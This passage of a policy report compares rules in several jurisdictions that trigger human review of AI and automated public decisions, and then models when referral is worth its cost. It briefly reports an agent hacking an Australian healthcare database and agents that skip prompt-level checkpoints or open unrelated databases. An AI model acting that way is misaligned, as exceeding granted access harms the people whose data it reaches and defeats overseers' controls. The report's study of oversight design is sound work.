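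Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The right applies when a deployer uses the output of most Annex III systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the right also covers decisions with a human in the loop. Perfunctory human approval therefore does not remove the right, although it might defeat a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR.

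Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because of late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervisors.

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems will apply to those already in service on that date only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A ministry could launch a benefits system in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and run it for more than two and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 applied.

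The right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it lies outside the chapter that the EU postponed and the consolidated timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives no later date for it. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules do not apply until December 2027. The transitional rule for existing systems also refers to the whole AI Act, with an exception for banned practices. A claimant who asks for an explanation now can rely on the start date, but the authority can reply that the law does not yet treat its system as high-risk. The authority seems to have the better argument until a court decides otherwise.

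### The United Kingdom's move to review on request

The imaginary council is British, so its letters fall under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Section 80 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. It came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes this change as one of the "most material" divergences from the EU GDPR since Brexit.

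A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires decision-makers to consider, among other things, how far they reach the decision through profiling. A minister may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which kinds of cases have meaningful human involvement and which do not. Those regulations could set a demanding standard, such as a requirement to open the source documents, or a weak one under which a signature is enough.

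Under the new rules, an office may generally take significant decisions by machine if it gives people information about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework. The event that triggers human review is now the claimant's request.

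The change for public bodies is smaller than it appears, because the old law already let them automate a decision if legislation authorised it. They had to notify the person, who then had a month to ask for reconsideration. Now they no longer need specific legal authority for the automation itself when they use only ordinary personal data.

Review on request does little to help the claimant with the monthly payslip. The council must tell her about the automated decision and let her ask for an officer to review it, but she is unlikely to suspect an error. The tenant who receives a refusal at least knows that the decision went against her.

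A stricter rule applies to special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. An office may not take a significant decision solely by machine if it relies even partly on such data, unless one of two conditions holds:

- the decision relies entirely on personal data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the office process; or
- the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and the processing also meets the GDPR's test of substantial public interest.

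This comes closer to a case-level trigger than anything else in the Act. Of two claims in the same system, the stricter rule applies only to the one that uses a claimant's disability record. Software can easily check whether a disability field contains an entry. A tenancy file is harder to check, because a single sentence in an old letter might mention a psychiatric ward, and a generative model reads the whole file and may use that sentence. A council might also meet the second condition through benefits legislation, and the rule would then not require an officer to read the letter.

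Police and other law enforcement bodies have a parallel scheme, except that they may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security. If they do, a person must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The government's summary, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, confirms that this reconsideration must have meaningful human involvement. The suspect does not have to request it and may not know about the decision.

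The intelligence services have a much looser test. Their decisions are not classed as "entirely automated" if the process includes an "opportunity" for a human being to accept, reject or influence them, even if no official ever uses it. Parliament chose different words for ordinary offices, which made it difficult for a council to argue that an unused power to intervene is meaningful.

On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened a consultation on updated guidance. The test in its earlier guidance, written for the old Article 22, was whether a person reviewed a decision before it took effect, had discretion to alter it, and did more than make a token gesture. The CJEU decided SCHUFA after Brexit, so British courts may consider that judgment but do not have to follow it.

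### What regulators and courts accept as meaningful

In joint guidelines in 2018, before generative AI reached public offices, the EU's data protection authorities said an organisation could not avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply an automated profile without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

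The Dutch data protection authority published practical guidance in 2025. According to the guidance, meaningful intervention depends on working conditions and software design as well as individual diligence, so an organisation has to consider time pressure, the information on the reviewer's screen and who is responsible for the process. The EDPS's checklist has similar requirements for EU institutions.

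An Austrian case tested these ideas on AMAS, a system that the Public Employment Service (AMS) developed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and place them in a high, medium or low group. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that AMAS used age, gender, education, health impairment, care responsibilities and other data. People in the low group kept access to 90–95% of support measures but could not get expensive specialised training.

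In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from January 2021. The Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS in December 2020. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that judgment in *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, and sent the case back for a fresh review. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025).

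The court held that the advisers' role was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". PPC Land describes several facts behind that conclusion:

- An adviser interviewed each jobseeker before assessing their prospects, and the training told advisers to look for factors the system did not know about, such as motivation, debt and housing problems.
- Advisers could correct the system's result, and were even obliged to depart from it where their own assessment differed. The software could not overwrite a correction.
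- They could see a detailed explanation of each classification and ask a colleague in the regional office to check whether it was plausible.
- Offices monitored how often advisers changed results, so that managers could intervene if someone routinely accepted them.
- Advisers had to record a jobseeker's disagreement and explain their reasoning, and an ombudsman handled complaints.

This standard requires more than a signature, and the interview may be its most important part because it gave the adviser evidence that did not come from the machine. A benefits officer who receives a generated draft and a generated summary of the same file has no such evidence unless they open the documents. An office that wanted to rely on the Austrian ruling would have to provide an equivalent to the interview, perhaps by having officers calculate income from the payslip before they see the draft.

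The ruling is less convincing on how advisers used their authority. The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without exercising their discretion. The court replied that AMS had taken sufficient precautions and that there were "no indications" advisers would treat the result as decisive despite their instructions. As reported, the court relied on training, rules and controls, not on how many wrong classifications advisers had corrected. SCHUFA, by contrast, included a finding about behaviour, that banks refused loans in almost all cases.

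Nobody will be able to test the Austrian prediction on the original system. AMS used AMAS only in a voluntary pilot and never carried out the mandatory launch planned for 2021. Although AMS won in court, the project is over because AMS had to delete its data, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*.

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

Critics of these tests can point out that a fully automated decision carries duties that a decision with human involvement does not, so an office can reduce its obligations by placing an official at the end of the process. Paying that official to approve decisions quickly costs much less than paying for a proper review. The result may be worse for the claimant than open automation, because the decision letter carries the authority of an officer who never looked at her payslip.

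The regulators reply that an officer who signs without reading does not count as human involvement. SCHUFA supports this position because the court looked past the formal decision-maker. This answers the objection on paper, but such cases are hard to detect. Under the British rules, an office that admits a decision was automated must inform the claimant and offer to have a person reconsider it. An office that wrongly believes its review is meaningful will do neither under those rules. The claimant may still have an ordinary right of appeal, but she would have no particular reason to suspect that the officer had not read her case.

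The AI Act handles the incentive better, because a system that drafts benefit decisions stays high-risk regardless of who signs the letters. Its oversight duties therefore apply to systems whose output a person reviews, where automation bias is a danger, as well as to fully automated ones. This advantage will have little practical effect until December 2027, or until 2030 for many existing public systems.

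The British reform weakens the incentive in a different way, because a council that may lawfully automate an ordinary award has less need to pretend that an officer decided it. The incentive remains strongest for claims involving health or other special category data, where the restriction on automated decisions does not apply if an officer is found to have been meaningfully involved. An officer may also need time to understand a medical history in these claims, so a regulator looking for nominal review could usefully start with them. It could ask the council for drafts that were wrong when they reached an officer and count how many the officer changed.

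## Rules in Singapore and Germany that set review by events in a case

Singapore and Germany both list events in a case that should bring in a person, and software may handle the remaining cases alone. Singapore published its list in 2026 as voluntary guidance for AI agents. Germany's parliament put most of its list into the tax code in 2016, for software that calculates tax by fixed rules. The American and Japanese rules classify whole uses of AI rather than events in a case.

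### The checkpoints in Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* advises organisations on deploying AI agents. Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, so it recommends "checkpoints", at which an agent must wait for a person's approval. It suggests four kinds of event that could justify a checkpoint.

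High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data, making a final decision in a field such as healthcare or law, and doing anything that may create liability. Changing the bank account where a council pays someone's benefit would plausibly qualify. IMDA sets no threshold for money or harm, so each organisation has to decide which actions are high-stakes.

Irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it cannot reliably take back an email to an outsider. The list suits a company whose agents mostly search and calculate, but a benefits office mostly sends letters and pays money. An agent that did both for the imaginary council would need an officer's approval on almost every claim, so the case-level trigger would send about as many letters for review as a use-level one. The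 council could exempt letters that it can easily correct, such as ordinary awards, but the framework does not explain how to decide which letters qualify.

IMDA's examples of atypical behaviour are an agent that opens a database unrelated to its work and one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Software can catch the database access by checking a list of permissions, but it needs a record of normal routes to catch the long one. A benefits office would likewise need a record of normal decisions. The software could still miss the monthly-payslip error, because a model that counts every monthly payslip as four weeks' pay makes that error as part of its normal behaviour.

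Users may also set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. A user whose agent shops for them is protecting their own money, but the user in a benefits office is an official who has a backlog to clear and does not bear the loss if a letter is wrong. Claimants would be better protected if they could set the limit themselves, for example by asking an officer to read any letter that cuts their award.

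IMDA also says the system should refuse an action by default if it cannot reach a human supervisor, or if the agent attempts something new for which the organisation has no approval policy. This prevents the software from carrying on in an understaffed office where referrals could pile up. The system refuses only the agent's action, so the claim stays open, but waiting can also do harm. A tenant whose landlord has gone to court needs a decision before the hearing, so the council would need a second officer who could approve urgent letters.

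A checkpoint works only if the agent cannot skip it. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal AI assistants, IMDA advises organisations to enforce approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. For instance, the council's payment software could reject any transfer without an officer's recorded approval.

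IMDA also recommends showing the approver short, clear requests instead of long logs or raw data, with useful additions such as the risk of the action or a confidence score. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require the approver to write a justification before approving.

A short request is enough for simple permissions, such as access to a database. For the claimant with the monthly payslip, a short request would show a complete file, an ordinary award and high confidence. The officer could find the mistake only in the payslip, and a short request leaves out that kind of raw data. IMDA partly addresses the risk of weak review by recommending regular audits of approvals, for example by tracking override rates.

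### How two companies apply the checkpoints

Dayos, a business software company, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an AI agent. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Example | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password reset | The agent, with the user's confirmation. A reviewer audits a selection of cases every two weeks. |
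| 30% | Correcting a link between two systems | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer approves it. |
| 10% | Changing security settings | People only |

The question about feasibility is a useful addition, because a checkpoint does little good if the reviewer lacks the time or information to examine the case. But Dayos set the tiers by type of request, so they resemble use-level triggers within one system. The agent also rates each request's urgency and complexity. If it misclassifies a risky request as routine, the request may never reach an engineer. IMDA reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence costs, but gives no figures for errors that the tiers missed.

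Tencent, the Chinese technology company, uses a more flexible arrangement for CodeBuddy, an agent that writes and runs software. CodeBuddy can read files without approval, but it needs a user's permission to edit them or run commands. Permission to edit lasts for one session, and permission to run a command can last for a whole project. The system can still require fresh approval if a later command looks suspicious. This could happen if a developer has approved a command that fetches a web page and a similar command later also writes an unexpected file.

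A benefits office could apply this idea by giving standing approval to ordinary award letters, except any that contain a new address. This would work in the case of the two former partners who were joint tenants, because software can compare addresses, but it would not catch an income error in a letter with the correct address.

### What Singapore requires of its own agencies

The framework does not bind companies or government agencies. In May 2026 an opposition member of parliament, Sylvia Lim, asked what triggers would turn it from a voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied that organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions go ahead without human review (MDDI, 2026). It did not name any event that would make this advice compulsory.

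Another member asked in July whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people. MDDI (2026) did not commit to this and pointed to existing laws and sector guidelines. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) confirms that Singapore has no legislation specifically governing the use of AI.

Singapore's agencies do have duties under IM8, the government's core internal policy for public-sector technology. IM8 links the controls on a system to its level of risk, according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. The agency that runs the system assesses the risk and chooses the level of controls, according to *About Singapore Government ICT&SS Policy Reform* from GovTech Singapore, which builds the government's digital services.

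MDDI (2026) told Parliament in August that agencies "must implement appropriate safeguards and human oversight" when they deploy AI. Almost 70% of public officers regularly use AI tools, partly to prepare drafts. MDDI (2026) had told Parliament in May that an officer who uses one to answer a resident remains responsible for the reply. Agencies must therefore provide oversight, but the checkpoints are only advice, because none of these statements specifies an event, a sum of money or a confidence level at which an officer must review a case.

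Singapore has set firmer limits in its software. GovTech has been piloting AI tools for officers, with a wider rollout planned for later in 2026 to a public service of about 150,000. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* (2026) reports that the tools block agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government. IMDA treats deletion and outside messages as actions that need a person's approval, but GovTech's tools prohibit them outright, so the safeguard does not depend on an approver noticing a problem. An officer can still, however, paste the agent's draft into an email without reading it.

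These arrangements may change. In October 2026, after an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database, a minister told Singapore's Parliament that the government was reviewing its safeguards for AI agents. Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, reports that agencies were also running trials. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the work was continuing in November.

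### Four events that send a German tax return to a person

Researchers at the Bundestag (2026), Germany's parliament, explain that German tax offices have a general duty to investigate the facts of each case, including facts that favour the taxpayer. Because no office could examine millions of returns by hand, section 155(4) of the tax code, the Abgabenordnung, lets an office issue an assessment entirely by machine unless there is "cause" for an official to handle the individual case. The publisher Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung* reproduces the German text.

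A taxpayer can create that cause. Under section 150(7), a return that may lead to a fully automated assessment must include a field for anything the taxpayer thinks an official should consider. An entry in that field counts as cause under section 155(4). For example, a taxpayer might explain there why a payment from a former employer does not fit any of the boxes. The software only has to detect that the field has been filled in, without interpreting the explanation.

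A risk flag also triggers review by an official. Section 88(5) allows tax offices to use automated risk management systems, and officials must examine whatever these systems flag. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, a state audit office, describes flags for items that a taxpayer declares for the first time and for large changes from the previous year. In principle, officials should deal only with the flagged points rather than the whole return.

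Officials must also be able to select cases themselves for a full examination. This lets them act on things the system was not programmed to catch, such as a local pattern of false invoices. However, an official who never sees the unflagged returns has little basis for choosing one.

Finally, the system must select a "sufficient" number of returns at random, but the code sets no percentage. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz notes that officials may not limit their examination of these returns to the flagged points.

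Officials can examine randomly selected cases poorly even when the law requires random selection. In *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer*, Bavaria's audit office (ORH) called for a clear improvement in how officials handled these cases. A committee of the state parliament took up the issue in June 2023.

The code also requires tax offices to check regularly whether their risk systems meet their aims, but it forbids them to publish details that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. A taxpayer who knew what size of deduction triggers a review could claim just below it. Secrecy makes less sense for checks that catch mistakes in the office's own software, because claimants cannot exploit a rule that recalculates their income.

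If none of the four events occurs, the law treats the decision as made once the machine finishes processing. The taxpayer can still file a formal objection, normally within a month, but has to notice a problem first.

### The German bar on automating discretion

Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers many federal authorities outside taxation and social benefits, is stricter. An authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means that the authority may choose between lawful outcomes, such as revoking a permit or only adding a condition. A margin of assessment means that courts review the authority's evaluation only in part, as with the marking of a professional exam. The states have their own procedure acts.

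This is a use-level trigger, because an authority can tell from the statute whether the decision involves discretion before it receives any applications. The trigger applies even when little is at stake, but not to a decision with very serious consequences if the law dictates the outcome.

The tax code has no equivalent general bar. It lets software attach conditions to an assessment if the federal finance ministry or a state's highest tax authority has ordered this by general instruction, so officials make the choice in advance for a whole group of cases. For social benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code permits full automation if there is no cause for an official to handle the case. This provision covers German housing benefit. *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* (Birner, 2023) examines the tax, social and general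 provisions together.

### What the German rules would do for a generated letter

The German provisions do not specify a technology, but they suit software that applies fixed rules to figures. Some machine learning may already be involved, since the University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* says that machine-learning algorithms have automated German tax assessment since 2017 and lists risk scoring among their functions. Even when machine learning produces it, a risk score is a much simpler output than a generated letter.

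The risk flags are poorly suited to generative AI because they detect problems in what the taxpayer declared. That makes sense when software calculates tax by fixed rules, since the office can test the calculation thoroughly before launch and then concentrate on the figures that go into it. But a generative model can produce a wrong letter from correct figures. The claimant with the monthly payslip has a steady job and a complete file that matches last year's, so a German-style system would flag nothing. The council would instead need to check the draft against the file, for example by recalculating her income with ordinary software.

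The free-text field transfers more easily, but it can reveal only unusual facts, not the model's mistakes, because the claimant fills in the form before the model drafts the letter. It would help the man on the canal boat, who could explain his mooring fees, but not the claimant with the payslip, who has nothing unusual to explain.

Unlike fixed-rule software, a generative model can read the entry, so an understaffed office might be tempted to let it decide whether the claimant's explanation deserves an official's attention. The trigger for review would then depend on the technology that the review is meant to check. The tax code avoids this by relying on the taxpayer's view that an official should look. A benefits office could keep that protection by referring every entry to an official, though some would contain nothing useful.

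Random selection transfers best to generative AI. If the claimant's letter were selected, an official would have to examine the whole case and would have a good chance of finding the payslip error. But the council would learn less from one error than a tax office would, because a generative model may not repeat its mistakes. A number of cases that is "sufficient" for checking a tax calculator may therefore be too few for checking a model that drafts letters.

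The bar on fully automating discretionary decisions matters more with generative AI because software can now write plausible reasons for them. A language model can explain in seconds why a family's hardship justified an exception, which a fixed-rule program could not do. The bar prevents an authority from issuing such a decision without an official's involvement, but it does not specify how closely the official must read the draft, so the review could again be nominal.

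The bar would also miss many difficult judgements. German courts generally review an authority's reading of a vague statutory term in full, so applying a word such as "appropriate" usually involves no margin of assessment. A model could easily misjudge what rent is appropriate, but section 35a would not require an official to be involved for that reason. It would not require one for the payslip either, because the law leaves no discretion about how many weeks there are in a month.

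### The seven jurisdictions compared

The table covers national or EU rules that name a trigger as a reason for human review or oversight. It excludes ordinary rights of appeal. "Binding" means that public bodies must follow the rule, although some rules allow exceptions. "Use" and "case" stand for use-level and case-level triggers. The Canadian entries describe the directive before its June 2025 amendments, and the German entries leave out EU law, which also applies in Germany.

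| Trigger | United States | Canada | Japan | European Union | United Kingdom | Singapore | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | None | None | None | Advisory, case | None | Advisory, case | Binding, case |
| Stakes | Binding, use | Binding, use | Binding, use | Binding, use | Advisory, case | Advisory, case | None |
| Affected rights | Binding, use | Binding, use | Binding, use | Binding, use and case | Binding, case | None | None |
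| Novelty | None | None | None | None | None | Advisory, case | Binding, case |
| Irreversibility | None | Binding, use | None | None | None | Advisory, case | None |
| Objection | Binding, case | None | None | Binding, case | Binding, case | None | Binding, case |
| Random selection | Advisory, case | None | None | Advisory, case | None | None | Binding, case |

The EU's use-level entries come from the AI Act, whose oversight duties for benefit systems do not apply until December 2027. Britain's entry for stakes comes from the government's AI playbook, which tells departments to have people validate high-risk decisions that AI influences. A minister described the playbook as guidance in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026), a record of parliamentary answers. The American and EU entries for random selection are recommendations to sample cases, though not necessarily at random, and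 the American one covers only hiring.

Singapore's entry for uncertainty refers to atypical behaviour, and its entry for novelty refers to actions that no approval policy covers. German law requires officials to examine flagged items, but the tax administration chose to flag those that a taxpayer declares for the first time. Singapore's user-set limits and Germany's ban on automating discretionary decisions are also triggers, but they fit none of the table's rows.

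Stakes and affected rights are the most common triggers, with entries for six and five jurisdictions respectively. Most of these entries are use-level. Objection has four entries, uncertainty and random selection have three each, and novelty and irreversibility have two each. Only Germany makes uncertainty and random selection binding triggers, and its rules predate generative AI.

Few of these triggers have a threshold that an outsider could measure. Canada is an exception, where a score above 50% brings in a human decision-maker, but the score rates the whole system. The EDPS suggests sampling 10% of decision logs, but only as an example. The American memorandum refers to a "significant" effect, IMDA to "high-stakes" actions and the German tax code to a "sufficient" number of cases, all without figures. Britain's housing ministry similarly tells staff to check all AI work "with an appropriate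 level of rigour", as quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2026).

A rule that requires review when a person objects needs no threshold, because the person has either objected or not. An auditor could tell from the records whether a German tax office had ignored an entry in the free-text field. The auditor could also count the returns the office drew at random, but could not tell from the tax code whether that number was sufficient.

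## Theory of when referral is worth its cost

Most of the rules compared above give no measurable threshold for review. Decision theory offers a way to set one, which is to refer a case when the harm that review is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the review.

### The referral formula

The comparison needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the output is wrong;
- d, the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects the error;
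- h, the harm that a correction avoids;
- c, the cost of the review, including the officer's time and any harm from the delay.

A review prevents harm only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices. Its expected benefit is therefore p × d × h, where p is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the probability that the reviewer notices an error, and h is the harm the error would cause. The office should refer the case when p × d × h is greater than c, the cost of the review.

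Suppose officers at the imaginary council catch 60% of the errors in the letters they review, and each review costs £6. The council's figures here and below are all illustrative. If an error would cost a claimant £400, reviewing a wrong letter prevents £240 of harm on average, so review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 2.5%. If the error would cost £20, reviewing a wrong letter prevents only £12 of harm on average, so the chance must be above 50%.

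The catch rate matters as much as the harm an error would do. If officers caught only 20% of errors, the threshold for the £400 error would rise to 7.5%. If they approved every draft without checking it, no letter would be worth referring, however much harm it could do. A council in that position would gain more by giving officers time and source documents than by making its triggers more sensitive.

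Because the formula multiplies p by h, an office needs an estimate of both.

| Draft letter | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Expected benefit of review | Worth £6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award with an unclear start date | 30% | £20 | £3.60 | No |
| Award to a tenant with two jobs | 3% | £400 | £7.20 | Yes |
| Renewal for a pensioner whose income has not changed | 0.5% | £400 | £1.20 | No |

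A trigger based on uncertainty alone would refer the unclear start date before the tenant with two jobs. If the trigger used only stakes, it would treat the tenant and the pensioner the same way, so officers would read both letters or neither.

Reviewers can also do harm, for example by changing a correct calculation. Let s be the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct output, and k the resulting harm. The office should refer a case when p × d × h − (1 − p) × s × k is greater than c. If officers spoil 1% of correct letters and each spoiled letter costs a claimant £400, the threshold for the £400 error rises from 2.5% to 4.1%. Even if review were free, it would do more harm than good for letters with less than a 1.6% chance of error, because nearly all of those letters are already correct.

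### Where rights set a limit

American constitutional law has a similar test. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government had to hold a hearing before it stopped a worker's disability benefits. In its opinion, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), the Court weighed three factors. The first is the person's interest, which corresponds to h. The second combines the risk of a wrong decision with the probable value of extra safeguards, much like p and d. The third is the government's interest, including the administrative burden, which corresponds to c.

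The Court decided that a hearing before ending disability benefits was unnecessary. These benefits did not depend on financial need, so it expected a mistaken termination to cause less hardship than the loss of welfare payments, for which it had required a prior hearing in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Most decisions also relied on routine medical reports, so a hearing would correct few errors. Recipients could already see the evidence and reply in writing. Housing benefit depends on income, so it is closer to the welfare payments in *Goldberg*.

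The Court used this balance to decide when a hearing should happen and what form it should take, not whether to hold one, because it had consistently required "some form of hearing" before anyone finally lost a property interest. The case concerned hearings rather than an official's check of a draft, but the rules described earlier set a similar minimum. For example, Germany's bar on fully automating discretionary decisions applies even when little money is involved.

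Giving h a very large value does not secure a right, because with any finite value the right stops affecting the cost calculation once the chance of error is low enough. The claimant who is refused one week's backdating has a right to a proper decision even if the model is correct 99.9% of the time. That includes a hearing from someone who has to answer her, which an accurate letter does not provide. The calculation also adds up gains and losses across people, so small savings on thousands of letters could justify a serious wrong to one tenant.

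The council should set aside time for legally required reviews first and use the formula to allocate the rest, even though this leaves officers less time for letters more likely to be wrong. If the law required the council to read 500 refusals at six minutes each, the reviews would take 50 hours, a third of the time of an office with 150 hours for review. That is a reason for a legislature to fund the reviews or narrow the right, but it does not entitle the office to skip them.

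### From the reject option to learning to defer

The formula comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1970), reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), derived the best policy for a machine that could either identify a character or reject it for rescanning or manual inspection. Under this policy, the machine rejects a character when the probability that its best guess is correct is below 1 − t. If correct recognition costs nothing, t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error.

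For a £6 review and a £400 error, t is 1.5%, so the council would refer any letter with confidence below 98.5%. The earlier threshold of 2.5%, which allows for the 40% of errors that officers overlook, corresponds to 97.5% confidence. Chow gave rejection a fixed cost and did not model mistakes in the manual inspection, so an office whose officers miss errors would refer too many letters if it applied the rule unchanged.

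Chow also showed that rejection has diminishing returns, because the share of rejected outputs that would have been correct grows as the machine rejects more. Another of his results lets an office calculate its error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without identifying individual errors, but only if the machine's probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data.

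Language models can now apply the rule to their own work. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derived the same threshold for a model that chooses between acting and asking a person. They proved that a systematic bias in the model's confidence raises the expected cost, because an overconfident model acts too often and an underconfident one asks too often.

Models also differed widely in when they escalated if nobody told them what errors and reviews cost. GPT-5-mini, an older OpenAI model, was as likely to act as to escalate when its accuracy was about 53%. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, that point was 91%. An office that lets a model decide when to escalate is therefore using a threshold that nobody in the office chose.

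The case of the claimant with the monthly payslip shows how overconfidence can prevent a worthwhile review. Her award is £16 a week too low, which comes to about £830 if the error lasts a year, so a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1.2%. If the system estimates that chance at 0.5%, it will not refer her letter. If the model actually mishandles 5% of monthly payslips, the expected benefit of the review is about £25, four times its cost, and the council would miss it because the estimate of p was too low, even though the formula was right.

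*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) extends the reject option to account for the reviewer's errors, an approach it calls learning to defer. It proves that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every input. In the paper's example, if a model is poor at detecting a rare form of melanoma but the doctor is even worse, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

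The basic rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. The paper also allows for a cost each time the system consults the expert. The expert may be better because they have information the model lacks, as when a benefits officer can phone a landlord. But an officer who has never handled a canal boat claim may know no more about mooring fees than the model, so the council should send that claim to a specialist.

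Madras and colleagues point out that if reviewers are biased against a group, a less biased model that learns when to defer should probably send them fewer of that group's cases. This could improve accuracy, but it would also deny human review to the people the reviewers had been treating unfairly. Where those people have a right to review, the office has to address its reviewers' bias instead.

Most of this work also assumes that the person decides the case instead of the model. But a benefits officer usually starts from the model's draft, and automation bias may make the officer less accurate than they would be working from the file alone. The council therefore needs to measure d when officers can see the draft.

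### Reviewing some letters or all of them

Suppose the council's model drafts 10,000 letters a year, of which 400 contain errors. A trigger refers 1,500 letters to officers, including 280 of the 400 with errors. The officers catch and correct 168 of those 280, or 60%. At six minutes a letter, reading the 1,500 referred letters takes 150 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all 10,000.

| What officers read | Hours | Errors in those letters | Catch rate | Letters corrected |
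|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 letters that the trigger refers | 150 | 280 | 60% | 168 |
| All letters, same catch rate | 1,000 | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| All letters, lower catch rate | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| 1,500 letters chosen at random | 150 | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| 1,500 letters from a weaker trigger | 150 | 200 | 60% | 120 |

Reading every letter corrects fewer letters than using the trigger only because we assume the catch rate falls from 60% to 40% when staff read everything. At any catch rate above 42%, reading everything corrects more letters but costs much more. If the rate stays at 60%, the other 8,500 reviews cost £51,000 and correct 72 more letters, or about £708 per correction, compared with about £54 for the triggered reviews.

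The catch rate could plausibly fall if officers reviewed every letter instead of only the referred ones, because errors would be rarer in the queue. About one in five referred letters contains an error, compared with one in 25 of all letters. Officers who rarely find a mistake may stop looking for one, and they may also tire. Controlled experiments, covered later, measure how many errors reviewers catch.

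The benefit of referral also depends on how well the trigger picks out letters with errors. If the 1,500 letters it flags contained fewer than 267 of the 400 errors, officers would correct more errors by reading every letter, even at the lower catch rate. Tests of detection methods help show whether a real trigger could concentrate errors this well.

Even if officers stay alert, reading every letter can leave fewer letters correct than reading only those the trigger refers, because officers sometimes spoil correct letters. If they spoil 1% of the correct letters they read, they spoil about 12 in the referred queue and 96 when they read everything. If they catch 60% of the faulty letters they read in either case, the trigger leaves 156 more letters correct than no review would, while reading everything leaves 144 more.

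There is medical evidence that dividing cases between people and a machine can produce fewer errors than using either alone. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied eye photographs that doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, compared with 4% for an algorithm that handled every image. Giving some images to the algorithm and the rest to doctors reduced the rate to about 3.5%.

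The method ranks cases by how much the expected machine error exceeds the expected human error, and gives people the cases that rank highest. Part of the gain came from the roughly 40% of images on which the algorithm made no errors. The rest came from using the time this freed for doctors to get more opinions on the remaining images. But doctors graded those images themselves, so the study does not show how well they would have corrected an algorithm's draft.

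### When referrals exceed capacity

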